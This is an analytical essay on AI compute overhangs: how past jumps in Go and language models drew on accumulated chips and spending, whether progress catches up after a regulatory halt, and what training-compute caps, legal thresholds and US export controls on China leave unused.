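Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. Google DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, at about 1,900 and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at about 3,100. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written the day before the Lee Sedol match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that much of this gap came from hardware. AlphaGo rated about 2,200 with one graphics chip, only slightly better than its rivals, and well over 3,000 with up to 280. On these figures, more chips account for roughly 70% of the gap, though the ratings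 come from different tests.

Brundage also thought that if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later with the same algorithms, hardware alone might have taken it from amateur to superhuman in one leap. In 2015, the same growth in hardware took it only from amateur to professional.

Using more chips during play was an advantage for about two years. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (October 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, using four of Google's specialised AI chips against that version's 48. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, so the archive of human games turned out to be unnecessary. But DeepMind had moved the compute from playing to training, and training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

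### GPT-3

The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, also appeared in 2017. By OpenAI's figures, training it took about one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute. That gap roughly indicates how much larger a language model someone could have trained if they had been willing to pay for it. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the hardware behind the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, and that companies used most of their neural network compute to run models and could move some of it to training.

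OpenAI published GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3, about a hundred times larger, in May 2020. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) found that training compute for ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months after 2010. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years, but OpenAI did it in 15 months. The training text came mostly from the web, where people had written it for other purposes, and unlike the ImageNet pictures, it needed no labels.

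GPT-3 was hardly a jump, though, compared with the largest earlier training runs in any field. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Language models were catching up with the scale that Go systems had reached two and a half years earlier.

Some of that delay was unavoidable. AlphaGo Zero could play its practice games on separate machines, while the chips that train one large language model have to exchange results constantly. Engineers had to work out how to do this at GPT-3's size, so the usable stock of compute in 2017 was smaller than the twenty-thousandfold gap suggests.

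The accumulated stock of compute lasted through GPT-4 and ran short at the end of 2024, when another hundredfold increase in training compute would have occupied all of OpenAI's chips for months.

### Reasoning models

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, several companies had strong pre-trained models and large fleets of chips, but had devoted very little compute to reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that this stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1, or a fifth of its pre-training compute. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, it took less than 1% of the pre-training compute.

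The less compute reinforcement learning uses relative to pre-training, the further a developer can scale it before total training compute rises much. If it uses 0.4% as much compute as pre-training, a hundredfold increase raises the total by only 40%. At R1's share, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 2.5.

OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute, which almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning compute. o3 did substantially better on tests of mathematics, science and programming. This is the only tenfold increase that Epoch AI could document. Performance seemed to rise steadily each time reinforcement learning compute was multiplied, much as it does in pre-training.

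A developer that started from R1's level of reinforcement learning compute and scaled it up tenfold every four months would match the compute of Grok 4's whole training run in about a year. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that reinforcement learning compute would catch up with the largest training runs by 2026, and that its growth would then slow to the usual rate of about fourfold a year. Ord agrees in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* that developers could scale so quickly only because they began from a very low base. Outsiders can't yet check whether developers used up this room for rapid growth by the predicted date.

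### How training compute grew as the stocks ran down

Measurements of the growth of training compute differ a lot by period and by the models that researchers include.

| Period and models | Doubling time | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1959–2012, well-known results | About 2 years | OpenAI |
| 1952–2010, milestone models | 21 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2012–2018, the largest well-known results | 3.4 months | OpenAI |
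| 2010–2022, ordinary models | 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2015–2022, unusually large models | 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2018–2020, the largest models | More than 2 years | Lyzhov |
| Since 2020, the largest models | About 5 months | Epoch AI |

Before about 2010, training compute grew roughly as fast as chips improved. At that pace, it would have grown about sixfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, instead of 300,000-fold. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and a smaller part to custom chips.

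Training compute seems to have grown as developers drew on a series of unused resources. Researchers took up graphics chips from about 2012, then learned to link many of them, and from late 2015 large companies began to spend far more. Sevilla and colleagues found that a group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo, used two to three orders of magnitude more training compute than the existing trend. The record for training compute then barely rose between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, as one would expect if the easy increases had run out. It has since grown about fivefold a year, which required companies to buy far more chips.

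The evidence for this story is weaker than it looks. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the very large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. Their main estimate included only 16 of these models, and they warn that the slower growth among them may be noise. Among models that set a new record, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015. They also found that compute began growing faster when deep learning took over around 2010, but without a sudden step. So graphics chips came into use gradually across the field, even though AlexNet was a sharp jump in one contest.

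*AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, claims that compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, more or less without a break, into the era of GPT-3. That is hard to reconcile with Lyzhov's figure of 1.5-fold growth between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, since doubling every 3.4 months would have produced about 550-fold growth. Even over the whole period from AlexNet to GPT-3, the doubling time was a little under five months.

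### Whether new methods or money made the jumps

A new method is often what lets developers use an overhang, so the fact that these jumps involved new discoveries does not show that the chips and data were incidental. The contribution of compute can be judged by estimating how large each jump would have been if developers had used the same method with the amount of compute that was normal in their field.

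AlexNet depended on new techniques. Krizhevsky and colleagues used the rectified linear unit because networks trained very slowly with the usual alternative, and they randomly switched off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the images. But an ordinary processor of the time, running at perhaps 20 billion operations a second, would have needed most of a year for the same training run. A team could hardly have tuned a network at that speed, so AlexNet is a fairly good example of an overhang.

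DeepMind's spending is a strong alternative explanation for AlphaGo's success. Brundage notes that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two at Facebook, whose own Go program was also improving quickly with neural networks. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year. AlphaGo may therefore have departed less from the long-run trend than it seemed to experts who had expected to wait another decade.

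GPT-3 is the clearest example of a jump that came from scale, since OpenAI kept GPT-2's basic design. The buildup before it was mainly in willingness to spend, so the jump drew on a spending overhang at least as much as a hardware one.

Among reasoning models, o3 is better evidence than o1 of a jump that drew on accumulated compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gain over its likely predecessor to a new method rather than to much more training compute, whereas the step from o1 to o3 came with ten times the compute. Even so, Epoch AI allows that better data and algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning got impressive scores after a reinforcement learning stage of under 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of R1's, partly by learning from reasoning written by one of OpenAI's models.

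### Why four chosen cases prove little

People remember these four cases because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how often unused capacity leads to a jump. Capacity can also go unused for years. From about 2000 to 2006, processors became about eight times faster, but according to computer-go.info this did little for Go programs, which couldn't use the extra power effectively. In 2006, a new search method made that possible.

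Important advances can also happen without much compute. OpenAI lists several, including Adam, a widely used training method whose inventors needed less than an eighth of the compute used to train AlexNet. Anyone who looked only at AlexNet and AlphaGo would overestimate how often progress depends on large accumulated stocks of compute and data.

In the four cases, developers took about one to five years to use up the accumulated compute and data, if Epoch AI's forecast for reasoning models was right. This is slower than the takeoffs of days or months that some people fear, but people, not AI systems, did the research in every case. None of these stocks built up because someone had stopped developers from training, so the cases are poor guides to what would happen after a pause.

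### Separating chips, data and methods

Christiano's chess test, which runs old and new methods on old and new amounts of compute, could also separate the explanations for AlphaGo's lead. Brundage suggested scaling up Crazy Stone or another rival program, Zen, to a cluster like AlphaGo's. If Crazy Stone had also gained 800 points or more, hardware would explain most of AlphaGo's lead whatever the method. A small gain would mean that the new method had made the extra hardware useful.

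The same test takes little compute for image recognition. Researchers could train AlexNet on a tenth of the images or a hundredth of the compute, and give the method that won in 2011 as much compute as it can use. For reasoning models, developers would have to publish scores at each level of reinforcement learning compute while holding the data and method fixed. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 come close but omit the compute figures.

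To learn how often overhangs cause jumps, researchers would need to record possible overhangs before the outcomes are known. For each field of AI, they could compare the compute used to train its best system with that of the largest training run in any field, then follow the field for five years. In 2017 the largest run used about 20,000 times as much compute as the best transformer, and a jump followed. If most fields with ratios that large then improved at their usual pace, the jumps in Go and language would look like exceptions.

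## Whether progress catches up after a halt

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes two simple paths that AI development could follow after a halt. Progress might resume at its old rate, so that a two-year halt would delay all later progress by two years. Or the underlying curve might keep rising during the halt, and progress might soon catch up to it. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but he doesn't know where.

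Suppose the largest training run starts at 1 unit of compute and normally grows fourfold a year, but governments stop it from growing for the first two years. The table gives the size of the largest run for each possibility, and for a middle case in which developers quickly make up half of the lost growth.

| | No halt | Old rate resumes | Half catch-up | Full catch-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
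| Year 2 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 3 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Year 4 | 256 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Year 5 | 1,024 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Lasting delay | None | 2 years | 1 year | None |

The concern about overhang is with year 3, when the largest run grows 4-fold, 16-fold or 64-fold. Whether progress catches up also matters to a company that halts alone. A company with a one-year lead that stops for a year loses the whole lead if it can only resume at the old rate, but regains it if it can catch up.

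Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if it had been trained with the same compute in 2018. Estimates of algorithmic progress give a rough answer. If pre-training methods improved threefold a year over the four years that followed, a team in 2018 would have needed about 80 times GPT-4's compute to match it. Developers who resumed after a halt with new chips and old methods would therefore fall well short of the pre-halt trend. Research on algorithms during the halt would narrow the gap, though perhaps only partly, because some methods show their value only in large training runs.

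Developers also learn from each run. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the same company did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. New models also speed up progress by earning revenue, attracting researchers and investors, and producing usage data, and a halt interrupts this. For these reasons he considers a full catch-up less realistic than the simple curve suggests.

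A sudden catch-up also requires the halt to end suddenly or developers to evade it. The law imposing the halt might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it in alarm at a foreign breakthrough. In the last two cases, nobody would have planned a gradual return.

### What happened to other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in a database of 135 technologies, most with records of cost and output over time, and in 21 historical case studies, several hundred graphs in all. A precedent would show a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then unusually fast growth because the technology's main input had kept improving. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

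The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned factories to other work, and apart from some records from 1947 on, it didn't resume in earnest until 1963. That year, a car powered by a jet engine, which had been developed for aircraft in the meantime, first broke the record. The record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. The jump came 18 years after the war ended, probably because private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. Few people were trying to break the record, and Heninger thinks someone would have put a jet engine in a car earlier if the record had mattered more.

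The graph for optical cables looks most like an overhang, because progress paused and then returned to its earlier trend. But the pause had a technical cause. Earlier generations of cable had usually needed one significant design change each, while the delayed generation needed three to work together. The pause therefore resembles Byrnes's missing algorithm more than a legal halt.

Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was a halt with an outside cause. Factory methods improved during the ban and other countries kept producing alcohol, so it might have become much cheaper once it was legal again. Heninger couldn't find comparable data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it. This is weak evidence against a catch-up, since the ban ended during the Great Depression.

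Navies between the world wars are a harder case. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 almost ended the building of new battleship fleets until it lapsed in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By one count, which treats a small escort carrier as three-tenths of a full-sized one, the American aircraft carrier force grew about eightfold during the war. Heninger found something like an overhang in total tonnage data for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He then learned from a naval specialist that the data were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The American growth is also hard to attribute to the treaty, because a country fighting a war across the Pacific would have built many ships anyway.

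Heninger concludes that overhangs are rare, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if governments lifted the ban at all. Temporary restrictions tend to have lasting effects. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. After an AI ban, investors might return quickly, but students and researchers who had chosen other careers would take longer.

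He also compares AI with nuclear power. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until new safety rules reversed the trend. If the underlying cost had kept falling despite the rules, lifting them would make reactors about a million times cheaper. Advocates of nuclear power hope for about a tenfold reduction, which would only return costs to their 1960s level.

The survey contains few cases like an AI halt. Heninger doesn't say how many of his graphs include a pause with an outside cause, so a rate can't be calculated from one near-match. A reader of AI Impacts objected that AI's main input would keep getting cheaper during a halt. The land speed record gives this objection some support, because engines kept improving and fast growth followed. However, record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, whereas AI developers are among the main buyers of the chips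 they use.

### How much of a halt extra compute makes up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates the effect of a halt during which compute keeps growing. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, capability F rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at its end. It grows at the rate

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(research compute)

where φ(F) is the help that AI gives to its own development, which rises tenfold between the two ends. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root, the *research capacity*, doubles every year. Gan takes the length of a full-speed takeoff, 18 months, from the AI Futures Project.

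Since φ depends only on how capable AI already is, getting from 0 to 1 always takes the same amount of research capacity, added up over time. If capacity starts at 1 and doubles each year, the amount that accumulates in 18 months is proportional to

2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83

After a 12-month halt, capacity starts at 2, and the takeoff lasts T months, where

2 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.83

This gives a T of about 11.2 months, so the takeoff ends in month 23 instead of month 18. Faster research makes up nearly seven of the twelve months, a little more than half.

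The takeoff shortens to 6.5 months after a two-year halt and 3.6 months after a three-year one. These results depend on the assumption that factories deliver chips at the same rate whatever governments do. If the stock of compute only doubled during a one-year halt, instead of quadrupling, the takeoff would last 14.4 months. If the stock didn't grow at all, the takeoff would still last 18 months and the halt would cause a full year's delay.

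### Whether catching up adds danger

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides the danger of losing control of AI into two parts. *State hazard* is the monthly danger from having a model of a given capability in the world. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, with half the danger from each source. The 75% is another judgment by the AI Futures Project, and the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%.

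Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month halt at the start of the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The world spends an extra year with the weakest and least dangerous model, but developers then pass through the more dangerous levels faster. The faster passage avoids about seven times as much state hazard as the extra year adds. A halt that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model people keep using during the halt is already dangerous.

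In Gan's model, catching up makes the world safer, contrary to the overhang worry, because Gan assumes that a step is equally dangerous however fast developers take it. Gan acknowledges that the worry returns if steps become more dangerous when taken faster. If taking a step twice as fast made it twice as dangerous, the same early halt would raise the chance of catastrophe by nearly 3 percentage points.

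Productive safety research has a much larger effect. Gan fits its productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgments, so a month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8% of all later danger. Under this assumption, a 12-month halt early in the takeoff that moves research compute into safety work leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe if developers then return to full research effort.

Developers could also choose not to catch up. Compute quadruples during the year, so they could follow their original schedule, a year late, using an eighth of their compute for research instead of half. If they do this after a halt at the very start, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. The chance is 20% when they catch up, but that halt starts six weeks later, so the slower return may not account for the whole difference. A government could therefore hold progress to its old rate after a halt by limiting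 the share of compute that goes to research.

A later halt is sometimes better than an early one. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful, the best time to begin the halt is month 9. Waiting until then lowers the remaining risk from 30% to 27%.

### A rival's shorter chase

Gan estimates how much growing compute shortens the time to respond to a cheating rival by modeling a follower that is six months behind the leader. Copying the leader's methods initially provides about 81% of the follower's progress, but there is less to copy as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If both countries pause and the follower later starts cheating, it catches up in less than 12 months.

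| Cheating starts | Follower in the main scenario | Follower with as much compute as the leader, no copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 2.4 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.2 months |

In this scenario the visible gap between the two countries doesn't change during the pause, so inspectors who compared only the countries' models would miss the growing danger.

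A follower that catches up with a paused leader doesn't necessarily win the race. In one case, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for the full three years as planned. The follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because it has much more research capacity and uses all the compute that has accumulated. To win, the follower would have to do something decisive with its temporary lead.

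The catch-up times are only a scenario, because Gan sets the follower's lag and the initial 12 months to match the AI Futures Project's guesses. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months hardly changes the result, and the follower's catch-up time after two years is then 5.8 months.

### How strongly research speed responds to compute

The exponent that links compute to research speed is called an *elasticity*. Gan's square root is an elasticity of 0.5, so 100 times the compute makes research 10 times faster. The AI Futures Project's figure is 25 times faster for the same increase in compute, an elasticity of about 0.7. Forethought used this figure to calculate how fast an explosion could be if Plan A failed. The table repeats the halt calculation for these and other elasticities, assuming that the takeoff would last 18 months without a halt.

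| Elasticity | Speed-up from 100 times the compute | Takeoff after a 1-year halt | After a 2-year halt | After a 3-year halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 0.3 | 4× | 13.0 months | 9.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 0.5 | 10× | 11.2 months | 6.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.7 | 25× | 10.0 months | 4.8 months | 2.0 months |
| 1 | 100× | 8.8 months | 3.1 months | 0.9 months |

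With an elasticity of zero, progress resumes at its old rate. Even with an elasticity of 1, a one-year halt delays the end of the takeoff by almost three months. The choice between 0.5 and 0.7 changes the takeoff after a one-year halt by only about a month, but it matters much more when the stock of chips is very large. With 10,000 times as much compute, an explosion that would otherwise take one year would take less than a day by Forethought's estimate, but almost four days with an elasticity of 0.5.

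A single elasticity may be too simple. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* combines compute with *cognitive labour*, the thinking that researchers do, including AI ones. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the formula is

speed = (½ × compute^(−0.2) + ½ × labour^(−0.2))^(−5)

If compute stays fixed, extra researchers help less and less, and progress can never exceed 32 times its starting speed. Extra compute becomes more valuable as researchers become plentiful. When labour and compute are equal, 10% more compute makes progress about 5% faster, which matches Gan's square root. With 100 times as much labour, the gain is about 7%, and close to the 32-fold limit it is nearly 10%. These gains come from running more experiments. A developer could also use new chips to run more AI researchers, which would increase the gain, but the extra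 researchers might duplicate one another's work.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the compute used for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, an assumption its authors call contestable. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If the assumption is right, developers could keep improving their methods on a growing stock of chips during a halt to large training runs, while a freeze on chips would slow those improvements too.

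### How to measure it

A direct test would give identical groups of AI agents different amounts of compute to solve the same research problem, such as halving the compute that a small language model needs to reach a fixed score. If a group with 10 units of compute takes 100 days, a group with 100 units should take about 32 days at an elasticity of 0.5, or 20 days at 0.7. Researchers would need many groups at each level because luck affects how soon a group finds a good idea. They would also have to vary the compute for experiments separately from the compute that runs the agents, because the two have different effects in Forethought's formula.

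Results from small models might not apply to large ones. A short test would also leave out the slowest parts of real research, such as waiting months for a training run to finish.

Company records could provide a rough check on the elasticity. OpenAI's computing fleet grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, so its research speed should have doubled each year if the elasticity is 0.5, or risen 2.6-fold if it is 0.7. But its staff, tools and models also changed, which makes the effect of compute hard to isolate. Projects that unexpectedly gained or lost chips would be better evidence, since companies normally give the most compute to the projects they expect to succeed.

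Another experiment could test how much developers lose by skipping an intermediate size of training run, as they might after a halt. One team would go straight from runs of 10²² FLOP to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, while another would do a run of 10²³ FLOP in between. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% of an H100's rated speed, each 10²⁴ FLOP run would cost about $2 million. If the two final models performed about equally well, a developer could probably use a large stock of chips in its first run after a halt. If the team that skipped the intermediate run ended up with a much worse model, developers would need a separate run for each tenfold increase, and it could take them most of a year to make full use of a hundredfold increase in chips.

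## What compute caps, thresholds and export controls leave unused

Several governments have laws that refer to the compute used to train a model, but most of these laws don't limit that compute. A developer that crosses a *threshold* takes on extra duties but can still train a model of any size, whereas a *hard cap* forbids training runs above a set amount of compute. An overhang builds up only if a limit stops developers from doing something they would otherwise have done.

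### Thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model is risky enough for extra rules if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can contest the presumption. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

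California and New York both set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California also counts compute used in later fine-tuning, and that the law mainly targets developers with revenue above $500 million a year, who must publish their safety plans. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Its main requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), is that developers publish a report on each new model by the time it is released.

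A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million at $2 per chip-hour, so having to publish a report is unlikely to deter a developer. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10²⁶, and Grok 4 used about five times that amount a few months later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would follow.

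| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment stalls | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

These May 2025 projections leave out unannounced models. They suggest that a cap at 10²⁶ would hold back more developers every year, so more of them would have unused capacity when the cap ended. By 2030, in the middle scenario, 11 models a year use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run.

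### What a hard cap would leave unused

Suppose a government caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years, and that this is the largest run anyone could do when the cap begins. If factories keep delivering chips and the largest feasible run grows four- to fivefold a year, it will be 64 to 125 times the cap by the end of the three years. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given performance three- to sixfold a year, a run at the cap will by then perform as well as one 27 to 216 times larger would have at the start. The cap therefore slows progress without stopping it, because developers use the gains from better methods as they arrive.

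A government that wanted to hold AI at the same level would have to keep lowering the cap. The table compares different rules, assuming that each year feasible runs grow 4.6-fold (Epoch AI's figure) and methods improve threefold.

| Rule | Cap after three years | Feasible run compared with the cap | Gain in effective compute of the largest legal run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | None | Equal | 2,600× |
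| Doubled every year | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 12× | 216× |
| Fixed | 10²⁶ FLOP | 97× | 27× |
| Cut to a third every year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,600× | None |

For each cap, the last two figures multiply to about 2,600. The schedule determines how much of the growth developers use during the three years and how much they can use afterwards, but not the total. To reduce the total, a government would have to slow chip production or research. Lowering the cap also makes cheating easier, because a run that exceeds it needs fewer chips. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s, while one of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1,400.

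The example also assumes that developers start with no slack. OpenAI's slack ratio was about 9 at the end of 2025, and a developer in that position would have a gap nine times larger.

A government could lift the cap in steps. If the cap rises by a factor of s each year while feasible runs keep growing by a factor of g, then

years until the cap no longer binds = ln(gap) ÷ ln(s ÷ g)

If the cap had been fixed, raising it tenfold a year would close the gap in about six years, with the largest run doubling every 3.6 months instead of the usual 5.5. Raising it twentyfold a year would take about three years. If the cap had fallen every year, tenfold increases would take ten years. Belrose doubts that governments would be that patient, so a cap that rises from the beginning may be the safest to remove, though it also restrains AI the least while it lasts.

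### How much compute research needs

The example assumes that research goes on as usual under the cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a July 2025 study by Peter Barnett of MIRI, estimates how much compute researchers need and is the source of Scher's figure of eight H100s. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including some from earlier versions of these models. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the original paper and noted how fast the hardware was. The transformer, for instance, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics chips.

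He then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. Limiting total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have excluded only about half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. But the two limits exclude different innovations. Nine of the 36 required hardly any operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and researchers didn't need to train whole models to check them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, a method for splitting a model across many chips, on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

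A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed all 36 innovations. The most demanding took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.4% of the cap. The compute used to develop new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett expects the typical one to take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. At that rate, the typical innovation wouldn't take 10²⁶ FLOP until about 2033, so a three-year cap at that level would do little to stop researchers from finding new methods.

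Although the much tighter cap, set at the compute of GPT-2's training run, would have allowed half of the innovations, it might have stopped most recent work, because all eight innovations dated 2024 took more compute than that. The count also treats every innovation as equally valuable. The Chinchilla rule, one of the two innovations that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable, took DeepMind about 10²³ FLOP to work out, far more than the tighter cap would allow.

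However, researchers may have used large budgets only because they had them. Barnett thinks they would run smaller experiments if compute were scarce and give up sooner on ideas that weren't working. He also points out that his totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so finding a method takes more compute than the original paper suggests. The first error makes the estimates too high and the second makes them too low, and nobody knows which is larger.

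A very tight cap would leave some methods undiscovered. Researchers would still have to find them after the cap ended, so that overhang would come into use slowly. A loose cap could leave unused some methods that researchers have already found but that only help in larger runs. Developers could use those as soon as the cap was lifted, making the jump larger than the 97-fold increase in physical compute.

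### Export controls on China

No government has imposed a hard cap on training runs, but American *export controls*, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, limit the hardware that Chinese companies can use. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a foreign data centre now needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to more than about 760 H100s or their equivalent. In 100 days, that many chips could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly two-thirds of the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

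ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute that Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100e, which implies a total of about 3.6 million. If one organisation could use all of it for 100 days, it could do a training run of 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eighteen times the size of Grok 4's. In practice the chips are spread across many companies and locations. But the calculation supports the compute researcher Lennart Heim's argument in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), which compares chips to production lines in a factory. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many or sell them widely. The controls therefore still allow China some large training runs, but they limit its experiments and the number of model copies it can run much more.

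ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese AI was six to seven months behind American AI, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities similarly shows an average gap of seven months, with a range of four to 14. American companies tend to keep their best models private for longer, which ChinaTalk's author thinks adds about two months to their real lead.

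These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's American level, which is harder to estimate. The second measure matters more for an overhang because it depends on the chips Chinese developers will have.

The 13-month figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. It calculates that this should give them a 13-month lead, and that *distillation*, here training on the outputs of American models, lets Chinese companies make up about half of it. A rough check gives a similar lead. If training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows about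 14-fold, so a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of a little over a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put a tenfold advantage at one to two years.

ChinaTalk suspects that copying is worth more than the Institute for Progress estimates, because copying includes more than distillation. A few months after American companies pay full price for training data and practice tasks, Chinese developers can buy them for much less. They can also read about techniques that already work, or steal them.

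ChinaTalk uses these figures to argue that the United States could slow its own companies without an agreement with China. At a 14-fold yearly rate, losing half its compute would set an American company back about three months, and Chinese developers would have weaker models to copy. The argument works for modest limits but not for the fixed cap in the example. If only American companies had to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP for three years, Chinese developers could do far larger runs with the chips they already have.

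### Whether scarce chips build up unused methods

Some people think a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to find better methods, which would become much more powerful with more chips. DeepSeek's techniques are the usual example. Barnett considers it plausible that tight limits would encourage methods that need less compute. Developers with small training runs can also take more risks, since a failed run costs them less.

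Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that developers with less compute find new methods faster. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and gain more from methods that depend on scale. American companies can also pay more for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough by a company with few chips.

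Chinese developers probably understand methods from both countries that they can't yet use at full scale because they lack chips. They are unlikely to have a large stock of methods that American developers don't know about. Even if Chinese researchers find unusually good methods, Chinese companies publish many of theirs, so American developers can use them too.

Some of that stock may be building up now. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model is late and may not come out until 2027. If the Chinese developer Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it might go from releasing a major model every six months to waiting more than a year between major models. Its researchers could keep testing new designs in small runs meanwhile. If Moonshot then regained that compute, it might combine a year's worth of improvements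 in a single model.

### What would happen if the controls ended suddenly

The chips that could be put to use soonest would be those already installed in Asian data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that the new rule has left the region with excess computing capacity. If the United States withdrew the rule, Chinese companies could immediately resume renting any of these chips that other customers hadn't taken.

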